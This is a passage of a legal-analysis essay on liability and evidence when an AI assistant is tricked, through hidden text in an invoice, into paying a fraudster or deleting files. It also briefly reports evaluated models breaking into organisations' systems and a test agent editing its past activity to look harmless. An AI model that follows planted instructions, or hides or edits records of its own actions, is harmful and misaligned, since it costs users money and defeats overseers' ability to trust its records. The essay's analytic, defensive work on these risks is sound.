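| A: the agent pays | Arguable: her consent may not have covered this account. A refund of £905 to £940 if she succeeds | Arguable: the fraudster deceived the agent before the payment, not her. £840 to £940 if she succeeds | Arguable: it depends on who "initiated" the transfer. At least $890 if she succeeds |
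| B: the user approves | Weak, unless the screen hid what she was approving | Probably yes: the false description led her to pay the wrong person. £840 to £940 | Weak: the bank will say that she initiated the transfer |
| C: the user pays | No: she ordered the payment herself | Yes, unless the bank proves gross negligence. £840 to £940 | No: no other person initiated the transfer |

The same approval record could help the British owner and defeat the American householder's claim. The owner's position improves as she becomes more involved in the payment, because her involvement shows that the fraudster deceived her. But each step the householder takes herself weakens her position by making it harder to say that somebody else initiated the transfer.

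This affects what each of them should tell the bank. In variant A, the British owner should claim under both regimes at once and ask the bank to state whether it treats the agent's acts as hers. The householder should say in her first complaint that an outsider took control of her agent. She should avoid saying that the agent "made a mistake", because the bank would then treat the agent like the nephew with the debit card.

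## When are the assistant's makers and operators responsible?

If her bank refuses a refund, the owner can try to recover the £940 by suing the fraudster, the model's provider, the company that built the assistant, the author of a tool it used, or a business that deployed it. She can't sue the assistant itself.

No court appears to have decided such a claim by a tricked user. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* gives the fullest guidance for England. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement on unintended harm for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The UKJT published it in July 2026. It doesn't bind judges but will probably influence them.

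### The fraudster

The fraudster is most clearly at fault. The owner can sue him for deceit if she proves that he lied deliberately, meant someone to act on the lie and caused her loss. In variant A he lied only to software, but that probably doesn't defeat her claim. In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), the English High Court accepted that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine that processes information for the victim.

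Her proof would be the email, including its hidden text, and the receiving bank's records of who opened the account. Those records may lead only to a false name or to someone who lent out an account for a fee, in which case she would need a defendant she can find.

### What the contract promises

The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes over harm from AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The owner's contract is with the company that sold her the assistant. Her loss is purely financial, and a court can award that kind of loss more easily for breach of contract than for negligence.

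She would have to prove that the company made a promise, that it broke the promise, and that she lost something as a result. Under English law, a contract for services usually includes a promise to use reasonable care and skill, even if the contract doesn't state it. The company may also have promised something specific, such as checking a supplier's bank details before each payment. She should keep a copy of the terms and the sales page from the day she signed up, because the company may change both.

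The written terms often remove much of this responsibility. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 made users responsible for the actions its assistant took for them. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 for American users capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the past year, whichever was greater. A householder who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $940 she lost.

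Such terms aren't always enforceable. In Britain an unfair term does not bind a consumer. A small firm can challenge an unreasonable term in a seller's standard contract, but it may lose that protection if Californian law governs the contract. Consumer law also gives the householder a claim if the company misdescribed the assistant. She would need to prove what the company said, that it was misleading and, usually, that she lost money because of it. An advertisement would help her if it claimed that the assistant detects fake invoices, but not if it only promised to save her time.

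According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a company that builds an assistant on another company's model may owe its customers more than it can recover from the model's provider, whose terms it had little power to negotiate. The paper describes these application developers as a "squeezed middle".

### Careless design

Somebody without a useful contract can sue in negligence. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused a foreseeable loss.

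Before any question about AI arises, the owner faces the obstacle that her loss is purely financial, since the invoice fraud injured nobody and damaged no property. English courts rarely award damages for such losses in negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant, a rule that goes back to *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). American courts have a similar rule. The owner can argue that a company offering to pay her bills took on responsibility for paying the right people, but she could hardly argue this about a model provider she never dealt with.

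In variant A, the agent acted autonomously because a bad actor had tricked it, so two of the UKJT's conclusions, both quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, support opposite answers on liability. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But it is "unlikely" to be liable when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company failed to stop misuse that it should have stopped.

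For a company that sells a bill-paying agent, the conclusion about autonomous acts seems a better guide than the UKJT's view of misuse. The UKJT supports that view by comparing the developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. The comparison doesn't fit the invoice fraud well, because the fraudster never bought or operated the assistant. He exploited a weakness in it while the owner was using it as its maker intended, and anyone who builds software to read invoices should expect some to be false.

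A successful injection still doesn't prove that the developer was careless, because no developer can prevent every one. The owner has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as holding any payment to an account the firm has never paid before. Her transcript shows what the agent did, but she also needs the company's design documents, security tests and earlier complaints to show what the company knew, and a record of which version was running that day.

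The company holds all of these. A&O Shearman's summary says a court may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records left the cause uncertain, which gives her some help. It also mentions simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. An expert could run the assistant on the fraudulent invoice many times, with and without the missing check, much as Shah reran agents with and without a suspect text.

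The UKJT also suggests that a developer who has issued updates to fix risks is more likely to owe a duty of care. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage updates. However, a developer who stopped issuing them would be more likely to cause harm and, if it owed a duty anyway, to be found careless.

The model's provider is harder to hold responsible. The UKJT thinks a provider is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of a general-purpose model. But injection is foreseeable when a provider sells its model for use in agents. The provider's better defence is that the assistant's builder decided to let the model send money without a check. The claim would then depend on the provider's test results, the warnings it gave the builder and whether the builder followed them.

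A plug-in's author may be a criminal who wrote it to steal, or a volunteer who made a mistake. Suppose a plug-in turns emails into plain text, so that hidden words look like all the others. To blame the plug-in, the owner would need the original email, the plug-in's output and its version number, and would have to show that the agent would have behaved differently without the mistake. Even then, a volunteer may have no money and no contract with her.

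Any of these defendants could argue that she was careless too and ask the court to reduce her damages. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the UKJT's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. If a court found the owner one-third responsible, it would award her about £627. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) adds that people using AI outside business are less likely to be found negligent, which favours the householder over the firm.

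### When a business puts the assistant to work

In the invoice fraud, the firm deployed the assistant itself, so it has no separate deployer to sue. The position is different if the tricked user is a customer.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The UKJT takes a similar view of English law. It says a court will probably treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking for it, but is unlikely to attribute the statement to the developer of the model or application.

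In the test at Bunq, researchers used a two-cent transfer to make the bank's assistant deliver a phishing message. A customer deceived that way could argue that the bank itself misled her. In variant C, a general-purpose assistant gave the owner the false bank details, and the company that made it could say it never claimed to know anything about her supplier. She would do better to argue that the assistant was badly designed than to treat its advice as the company's own statement.

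According to Mishcon de Reya, an employer is not vicariously liable for an AI's acts in English law, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is at fault. The employer can be liable for an employee who misuses the AI. It can also owe a duty that it cannot pass to anyone else. For example, a hospital trust may have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step, and could then seek a contribution from the developer. Such duties mostly concern people's safety, so they would seldom help someone who had lost only money.

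An American case may extend liability to vendors. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The court did not find Workday liable in that ruling.

| Defendant | The owner's best claim | What she must prove | Records she needs |
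|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Deceit | A deliberate lie that caused the payment | The original email; the receiving bank's account records |
| Model's provider | Negligence, and a weak claim for money alone | A duty to her, and a careless failure to address a known weakness | Test results; warnings to the builder; the model version |
| Assistant's builder | Breach of contract | A broken promise, or a lack of reasonable care | The terms and sales page; design and test records; the transcript |
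| Tool's author | Negligence | A fault in the tool that changed the agent's behaviour | The tool's input, output and version |
| Deploying business, if separate | Negligence or misstatement | Careless choice or supervision, or a false statement made in its name | Permissions, approvals and the words shown to the user |

### The EU's rules on defective products

A claimant in a product liability case does not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have to put its rules into their national law.

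The directive doesn't cover the invoice fraud. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used even partly for work. The directive's recitals add that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, so the householder's $940 would not qualify either if she lived in France, because the payment didn't damage anything she owned.

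The rules are much more useful when an assistant destroys something. Suppose hidden text in an email makes a French family's assistant delete their photographs, and a specialist charges €600 to recover them. The family can claim the €600. If they could restore the photographs from a backup for free, they would probably have no material loss to claim.

The family must show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A weakness that lets strangers give an agent orders could count, since the recitals list cybersecurity vulnerabilities among possible defects. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not make a defective assistant safe. The company's best argument is that the public can't expect perfect protection from injection when nobody knows how to provide it. The family could answer that people can expect an agent to ask before permanently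 deleting ten years of photographs, and that any developer could add that step.

The family also gets help with the evidence, in stages:

1. They present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the email and the time of the deletion.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, and can require it in a form they can understand.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It makes the same presumption if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
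4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, and can ask the court to order disclosure of the family's evidence too.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that deleted its transcripts last month can say that it has nothing to hand over. The recitals close part of this gap by extending the presumption of defect to products that lack legally required logging. But the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and an ordinary household assistant probably isn't one, so the family may have to rely on the fourth step.

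The hacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability, although the family's own fault can. Contract terms cannot exclude that liability. The model's provider can be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the company that built the assistant. The builder is liable for an outside plug-in only if it supplied the plug-in, or authorised or consented to its use. Merely making the connection possible is not consent.

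The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a paid product is responsible for it. An assistant launched before December 2026 stays under the 1985 rules until its maker substantially modifies it, and an update can count as a substantial modification. Since developers change their models often, this limit may soon matter little.

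### Britain and the United States

Britain's equivalent law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably doesn't cover assistants. Mills & Reeve report the UKJT's view that the Act is confined to tangible products and leaves out pure software and AI supplied as a service. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, opened its *Product liability* consultation in October 2026. It proposes to include AI systems, add a presumption of defect for cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, and allow compensation for destroyed data. Its main proposals do not include compensation for money lost to a fraudster. The commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

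The government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). It has not said whether victims would gain a right to sue or whether vendors would only have new duties.

PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on theories of this kind, which can include defective design, missing safeguards and failure to warn. A private claimant who had lost only money would still face the US rule on purely financial losses. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse.

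### California's ban on blaming the machine

California already has an equally broad law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The announcement by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm, so she seems to have had mainly AI companies in mind, but the word "used" also covers the owner of a two-person firm.

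Suppose the firm is in California, and hidden text makes its agent delete a client's files from a shared folder. The client spends $10,000 restoring them and sues the firm's owner. The client still has to prove that the owner failed to take ordinary care, because AB 316 doesn't make her automatically liable. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis sets out ordinary care as the general standard. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* fairly calls the ban on arguing that the AI acted autonomously "narrow but targeted".

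The owner also keeps her best defence, which is that a criminal tricked the agent. The statute lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If the transcript survives, she can point to the hidden text and blame the fraudster. If the transcript is lost, she can truthfully say only that she didn't delete the files and the assistant must have done it, which sounds much like the defence that AB 316 forbids. The law could therefore hurt a tricked user most when she has lost her evidence, or when the agent failed with no attacker involved.

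An older Californian rule makes this worse by generally letting a claimant collect all their financial losses from any one of the jointly liable defendants. If a jury found the fraudster 70% responsible, the assistant's company 20% and the owner 10%, the client could still demand all $10,000 from the owner and leave her to pursue the other two for their shares.

### Who should pay?

The economic answer, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The American judge Learned Hand put a related idea into a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost is lower than the loss it would be expected to prevent:

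B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells its agent to 100,000 small firms, and one in 1,000 loses £940 each year to a false invoice. The total loss is £94,000 a year. If a check on new bank details would prevent all of these frauds and cost the company £50,000 a year, the company should add it. An owner who telephoned the supplier before each of her forty payments a month would spend 24 hours a year on three-minute calls to avoid an expected loss of 94p.

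The opposing argument, as in the dispute over consent, is that the owner chose to delegate and set the agent's limits. The company cannot know which of her suppliers has really changed banks. This is a good reason to hold her responsible for the settings she chose, provided she understood them, but a poor reason to make her pay for a weakness in a model she could not inspect.

A third approach makes whoever holds the evidence bear the loss, unless they can show they were not at fault. An episode in July 2026 shows how one-sided the evidence can be. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic, none of the three had noticed. The models were being tested with reduced safeguards, so the episode doesn't show how often ordinary assistants cause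 such harm. But the three organisations could not have begun a claim without Anthropic's records. This approach can also reward a company for keeping no records, unless the law counts missing records against it.

The human operator can also be blamed simply for being closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. She argues that they take the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice at flying it by hand at altitude. The owner in variant B is in a similar position. She is expected to supervise the system, but it hides the account number she would need and then stores her click as proof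 that she agreed.

The usual reply is that people take less care when somebody else is held responsible for their mistakes. A fatal accident in 2018 partly supports this. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators blamed her inattention and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's argument explains why they charged her and not the company, but it was still unreasonable for her to watch television at the wheel.

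Both arguments can be right about different kinds of care. The threat of liability can't make an owner see hidden text, and the experiments on noticing deception suggest it would not make her much better at spotting a compromised assistant. But liability can affect whether she gives the agent her password, removes its spending limit or clicks past a warning that names an unfamiliar account. A sensible rule would make her share the loss when she made such a choice with clear information, and otherwise leave the full loss with the company that built the assistant.

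That company could then recover part of the money from the model's provider or a tool's author if either was at fault. All three are better able to pay for experts and obtain each other's records than the owner, who could not sensibly spend thousands of pounds on an expert to rerun her agent over £940. The company would probably pass the cost on to its customers, but in the invented example that comes to 94p each a year, even without the check.

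## How would a court weigh a claim that the assistant did it?

A court has to decide whether to believe the owner when she says the assistant did it, both if she sues over her £940 and if a client sues her over vanished files. Courts have heard similar accounts for more than twenty years from people who blamed malicious software for what their computers had done. Lawyers call this the Trojan horse defence, after programs that look harmless but secretly do something else.

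### A port and a classroom

In September 2001 an attack from the computer of Aaron Caffrey, a teenager in Dorset, froze the web server of the Port of Houston in Texas. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* describes his 2003 trial as the UK's first jury trial under the Computer Misuse Act. Caffrey admitted that he belonged to a hacking group and that the attack had come from his machine, but he said other hackers had launched it with a Trojan and planted the evidence against him.

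According to ZDNet's *The case of the Trojan Wookiee*, the evidence against Aaron Caffrey included a list of 11,608 vulnerable servers and a suspicious script signed by someone called Aaron, both found on his hard drive. A ZDNet report of 9 October 2003, which Feher reposted to a security mailing list, said an expert witness saw no sign that anyone had planted this evidence. Nobody found a Trojan. SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004) recounts that Caffrey argued it had deleted itself, and the prosecution replied that no such technology existed. Packet Storm reported that the judge told the jurors both sides accepted where the attack came from, so they had to decide who had started it and who had written the script. The jury acquitted Caffrey.

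English juries give no reasons, so Caffrey's acquittal shows only that the jurors weren't sure he was guilty, not that there was a Trojan. Karl Schofield, another English defendant, had much stronger evidence. A defence expert found a Trojan on his computer, and prosecutors accepted that it had probably downloaded the 14 indecent pictures of children that led to his arrest, according to Pinsent Masons' *Trojan horse defence results in child porn acquittal*.

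A jury convicted Julie Amero even though she had similar evidence. In October 2004 she was a substitute teacher in Norwich, Connecticut, when pornographic pictures appeared on a classroom computer in front of her pupils. Prosecutors said she had visited pornographic sites. A police detective relied on the computer's browsing records, but the police had not searched it for malicious software. The judge limited the defence expert's testimony because Amero's lawyer had not disclosed it in time. In January 2007 the jury found her guilty of four felonies, which carried up to 40 years in prison.

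Volunteer specialists then examined a copy of the disk and found adware, which can open advertising pages by itself. The prosecution had also treated a red link as proof that she had clicked it, but the page's code had made the text red. The judge ordered a new trial after findings from the state's forensic laboratory cast doubt on the trial evidence, but the new trial never took place. In 2008 Amero pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct, paid $100 and gave up her teaching licence, so no court decided who or what had opened the pages.

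Examiners now try to test such claims before trial. They copy the working memory as well as the disk, since some malware leaves traces only in memory. If they find a malicious program, they work out whether it could have done the act and whether it was running at the time, and compare the result with network records that the suspect could not have changed. They also look at what the supposed malware left unchanged, because selective damage would need explaining. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* mentions an American accountant named Pitts, whom a jury acquitted of tax evasion after he blamed a virus that had changed his own documents but not his clients'.

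### When there is no malicious program

An investigator can ask the same questions about an agent: whether it could have done the act, whether it was running, and whether outside records agree. The absence of malware was among the best points against Caffrey, but it means much less with an agent and proves almost nothing about variant A. The agent is ordinary software that the owner installed and connected to her accounts, and the attacker may have contributed only a sentence in an email. Finding no hidden text would be more telling, provided that the investigator has everything the agent read.

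Courts also consider whether an act was in character. Malware often does things its victim never did, whereas a hijacked agent may do something as routine as paying a regular supplier the usual amount. In the invoice fraud, only the account number is unusual. This helps explain why the owner noticed nothing, but it also leaves less evidence of an intruder.

Prosecutors in 2003 found Caffrey's self-deleting Trojan far-fetched, but today an agent that controls a mailbox can delete the email that misled it. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an agent that edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. The agent's owner still has an advantage over Caffrey if her agent keeps a transcript, because the transcript should record the deletion too, and the author of a Trojan has no reason to keep such a record.

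### Who has to prove it

In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. English judges usually tell jurors to convict only if they are sure. The user doesn't have to prove that somebody hijacked her assistant, but in practice she needs some evidence that makes it a real possibility. In England, jurors may hold it against her if she first mentions the assistant at trial when she could reasonably have mentioned it to the police. An honest victim may not have known about the hidden text when the police questioned her, and would have to explain that.

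In most civil cases, the person making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not. Suppose an assistant used its owner's account to break into another company's database, and the evidence leaves a 70% chance that the owner directed it and a 30% chance that hidden text did. Courts don't put numbers on their doubts, but a criminal jury that saw the case this way should acquit her. The other company could still win damages from her on the same evidence. If she sued the assistant's builder, claiming that hidden text was to blame, she would lose.

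The effect of a missing transcript therefore depends on the case. Payment disputes have their own rules, some of which put the burden of proof on the bank.

| Case | Who must prove what | Effect if nobody has the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor charges the user with a break-in | The prosecutor: that she did it and meant to | Tends to help her, if other evidence makes a hijacked agent a real possibility |
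| A client sues the user over deleted files | The client: that her carelessness caused the loss | Hurts the client at first, but hurts her more if the account log and her settings already suggest carelessness |
| The user sues the assistant's builder | The user: that the assistant failed her and the builder is responsible | Usually defeats her claim, unless the court blames the builder for the gap |

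### Getting an agent's transcript into an American court

To show that the transcript is genuine under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the owner needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what she says it is. She could describe how the assistant stores its sessions and show that the process produces an accurate result.

Under Rule 902, she may not have to pay to bring a technician to court. A qualified person can instead provide a written certificate for records generated by an electronic system or for data copied from a device. Certifying copied data usually relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone changes even one character. A matching hash shows that the copy is the same as the file on the laptop, but not that nobody had altered the file before the examiner copied it.

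The owner's opponent may object that the transcript is hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that it is true. The hearsay rule covers statements by people, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, considers it "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A transcript also contains people's words, so a court may have to consider each statement separately. The invoice's hidden text is not hearsay if the owner offers it to show what the agent read, since her case is that the text was false. The agent's statement that the supplier had changed banks is not hearsay either, because she offers it to show what the agent told her. Her own earlier message, "I only ever pay approved accounts", is hearsay if she offers it to prove that she did so, although her opponent can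 use her messages against her.

The business records exception covers records that an organisation makes at the time, as a regular part of its work, unless something suggests they are untrustworthy. A bank's payment log should qualify easily. A small firm could argue that its assistant's session files qualify too, but the opposing party would point out that the assistant or the owner could edit some of them.

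The rules are less clear about an AI's analysis of the evidence. Suppose the owner asks an attribution tool what caused the payment and gives the court its answer. An expert who offered the same opinion would have to show that her method was reliable, but the existing rules do not clearly require this when the owner submits only a printout. A proposed Rule 707 would require that proof. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

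In May 2026 the Advisory Committee revised the proposal but did not advance it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. Under its commentary, judges should consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. That would be a hard test for tools that often fail to trace a particular value to its source. The draft probably would not affect an ordinary log of the agent's tool calls, because such a log contains no expert opinion.

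Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

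The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate evidence. If the bank claimed that the owner's transcript was fabricated this way, it would first have to produce evidence from which a court could find fabrication. The owner would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. This seems fair, because the bank couldn't dismiss every transcript just because a chatbot could have written one, and the owner would have to meet the higher standard only when there was a real reason for suspicion.

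### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" until someone shows otherwise. Once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output must prove that it worked.

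The burden used to be on the party relying on the computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded statements in computer-produced documents unless that party showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, Parliament did so in 1999, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

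The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch of taking the money. There were reportedly more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). An increase that large should have made prosecutors suspect the software. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, for supposedly stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly sought fuller access to Horizon's data. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which built Horizon, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining Horizon convictions in England and Wales.

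In theory, any of the subpostmasters could have rebutted the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A user whose assistant runs on a provider's servers has the same problem.

In the invoice fraud, the presumption does less harm when applied to the bank's record, because the record is accurate and only the inference from it is wrong. It would be more dangerous for a prosecutor to apply the presumption to the agent and argue that, because the agent was working properly, it must have done what she told it to do. An agent can follow hidden text without crashing or miscalculating, so a court should consider where its instructions came from separately from whether it was working.

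Reform has moved slowly. In a call for evidence that closed in April 2025, the ministry suggested limiting any change to evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as emails and text messages. An agent's transcript contains both kinds. The reform would not cover the stored invoice, but it would presumably cover the agent's summary of it.

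Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026, then withdrew the amendment. By March, ministers and peers were discussing changes to court procedure that would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system. The bill has since become law, apparently without ending the presumption. The government worries that a broad change would slow down ordinary prosecutions because so many rely on computer evidence. Although that is a good reason not to demand a certificate for every text message, it is a poor reason to withhold the relevant records from a defendant who disputes what a complex system did.

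### Records on the provider's servers

The provider's copy of the transcript is harder to dispute than the owner's and may contain more, such as the model's full reasoning. Anthropic had that reasoning when it investigated its models' break-ins and considered it highly probative, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The AI Security Institute had only a provider's summaries of its agent's reasoning and warned that these might be less faithful than the full text.

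In Britain and the EU, an individual can ask a company for the personal data it holds about her. The request is normally free, and the company usually has a month to answer. The answer should include much of her conversation history, but not the company's safety tests. Her firm has no such right. California gives its residents a similar right against larger businesses, which normally have 45 days to answer.

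For anything else she may need a court order. An English judge can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before she sues. If the provider is not at fault but its service was used in the fraud, the judge can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires the provider to hand over information that identifies the wrongdoer. Either order would probably cost far more than £940 to obtain.

In the United States, an accused user could subpoena records. The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that carry or store people's messages may disclose, and it is uncertain how far the Act covers conversations with an assistant. Her consent should allow disclosure from her own account, but not from the fraudster's. Prosecutors can obtain a search warrant, but a defendant cannot, so she depends partly on investigators to look for evidence that might clear her. In England, police must follow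 reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect.

She also has to act before the provider deletes the records. American investigators, unlike private individuals, can require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once for another 90. In both countries, people and companies generally have to keep relevant records once they expect to be in a lawsuit, but a provider with no stake in the dispute may have no duty to keep them until it receives a court order or subpoena. Her letter should identify the account and the session, ask the provider to suspend deletion and, if she may sue the provider, say so.

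Courts can override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said its duty to keep new chats ended that September. A court is unlikely to order anything so broad in a dispute over one invoice, but a request to preserve a single named session is much narrower.

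### When the records have gone

A provider that deleted a transcript on its usual 30-day schedule, before anyone complained, probably did not breach a duty to preserve evidence. In American federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept, because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

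English judges have more freedom to draw inferences. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith would not produce them, the court told the jury to value them as the finest that could have fitted the setting. By the same logic, a provider that destroyed a transcript after receiving the owner's letter could expect a judge to assume the transcript would have helped her.

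The rule also applies to the owner. If she deletes her history after the bank asks for it, a court can infer that the history contained something she wanted to hide. If the agent deleted the email because it followed instructions hidden in text, she did not intend to hide anything. She would have a harder time explaining the deletion if she had already learned of the fraud and left the agent connected.

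A criminal defendant has limited protection when the police lose evidence. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates the US Constitution's guarantee of due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood lost under that rule, and a DNA test cleared him in 2000. English courts can stop a case if the loss makes a fair trial impossible, but they rarely do.

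### Telling a victim from a liar

A dishonest user has a reason to blame her assistant. If she sends £940 to a friend and persuades the bank to refund it, the two of them gain £940. Honest victims and liars will both say the assistant did it, so the statement alone is very weak evidence.

Canadian judges have guidance on a similar problem, people dismissing genuine recordings as AI fakes. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that a judge should not accept such a claim merely because the technology exists, but should not dismiss it without considering it either. In *R v Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police camera footage. A court could treat a claim that the assistant did it the same way, by asking for evidence of what that particular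 assistant did on the day in question.

| Variant | Observation | Effect on her claim | Could a dishonest owner fake or explain it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The mail provider's copy of the invoice contains the hidden text and arrived before the payment | Supports | Not afterwards, but she could have sent it herself in advance |
| A | The transcript shows the agent reading the invoice and paying, with no message from her in between | Supports | She could edit a copy on her laptop, but not the provider's |
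| A | She gave the agent the new account number before the invoice arrived | Undermines | She might blame an earlier false message, which investigators could look for |
| B | The approval screen showed only "the usual supplier payment" | Supports | She could fake a screenshot, but not easily the builder's stored copy of the screen |
| B | The bank's app showed the new account and a specific fraud warning, and she confirmed | Undermines | She can say she didn't read it, which is often true of honest people |
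| C | The assistant gave her the number minutes before she entered it | Supports | She could have planted the invoice and then asked about it |
| C | She already had the number from somewhere else | Undermines | She might say the fraudster contacted her twice, and would need the other message |
| All | Unconnected firms received the same hidden text and account number | Strongly supports | Only by running a wider fraud |
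| All | The money reached someone she knows | Strongly undermines | She would need to show that a fraudster was using that person's account |

The table suggests two kinds of liar. One is an opportunist who makes a payment she regrets, or steals from her employer, and later blames the assistant. She can write a false transcript in an afternoon, but she can't put a backdated email on her mail provider's server or add a session to the model provider's logs. Independently held copies of the records should expose her, so a court should give them more weight than anything from her laptop.

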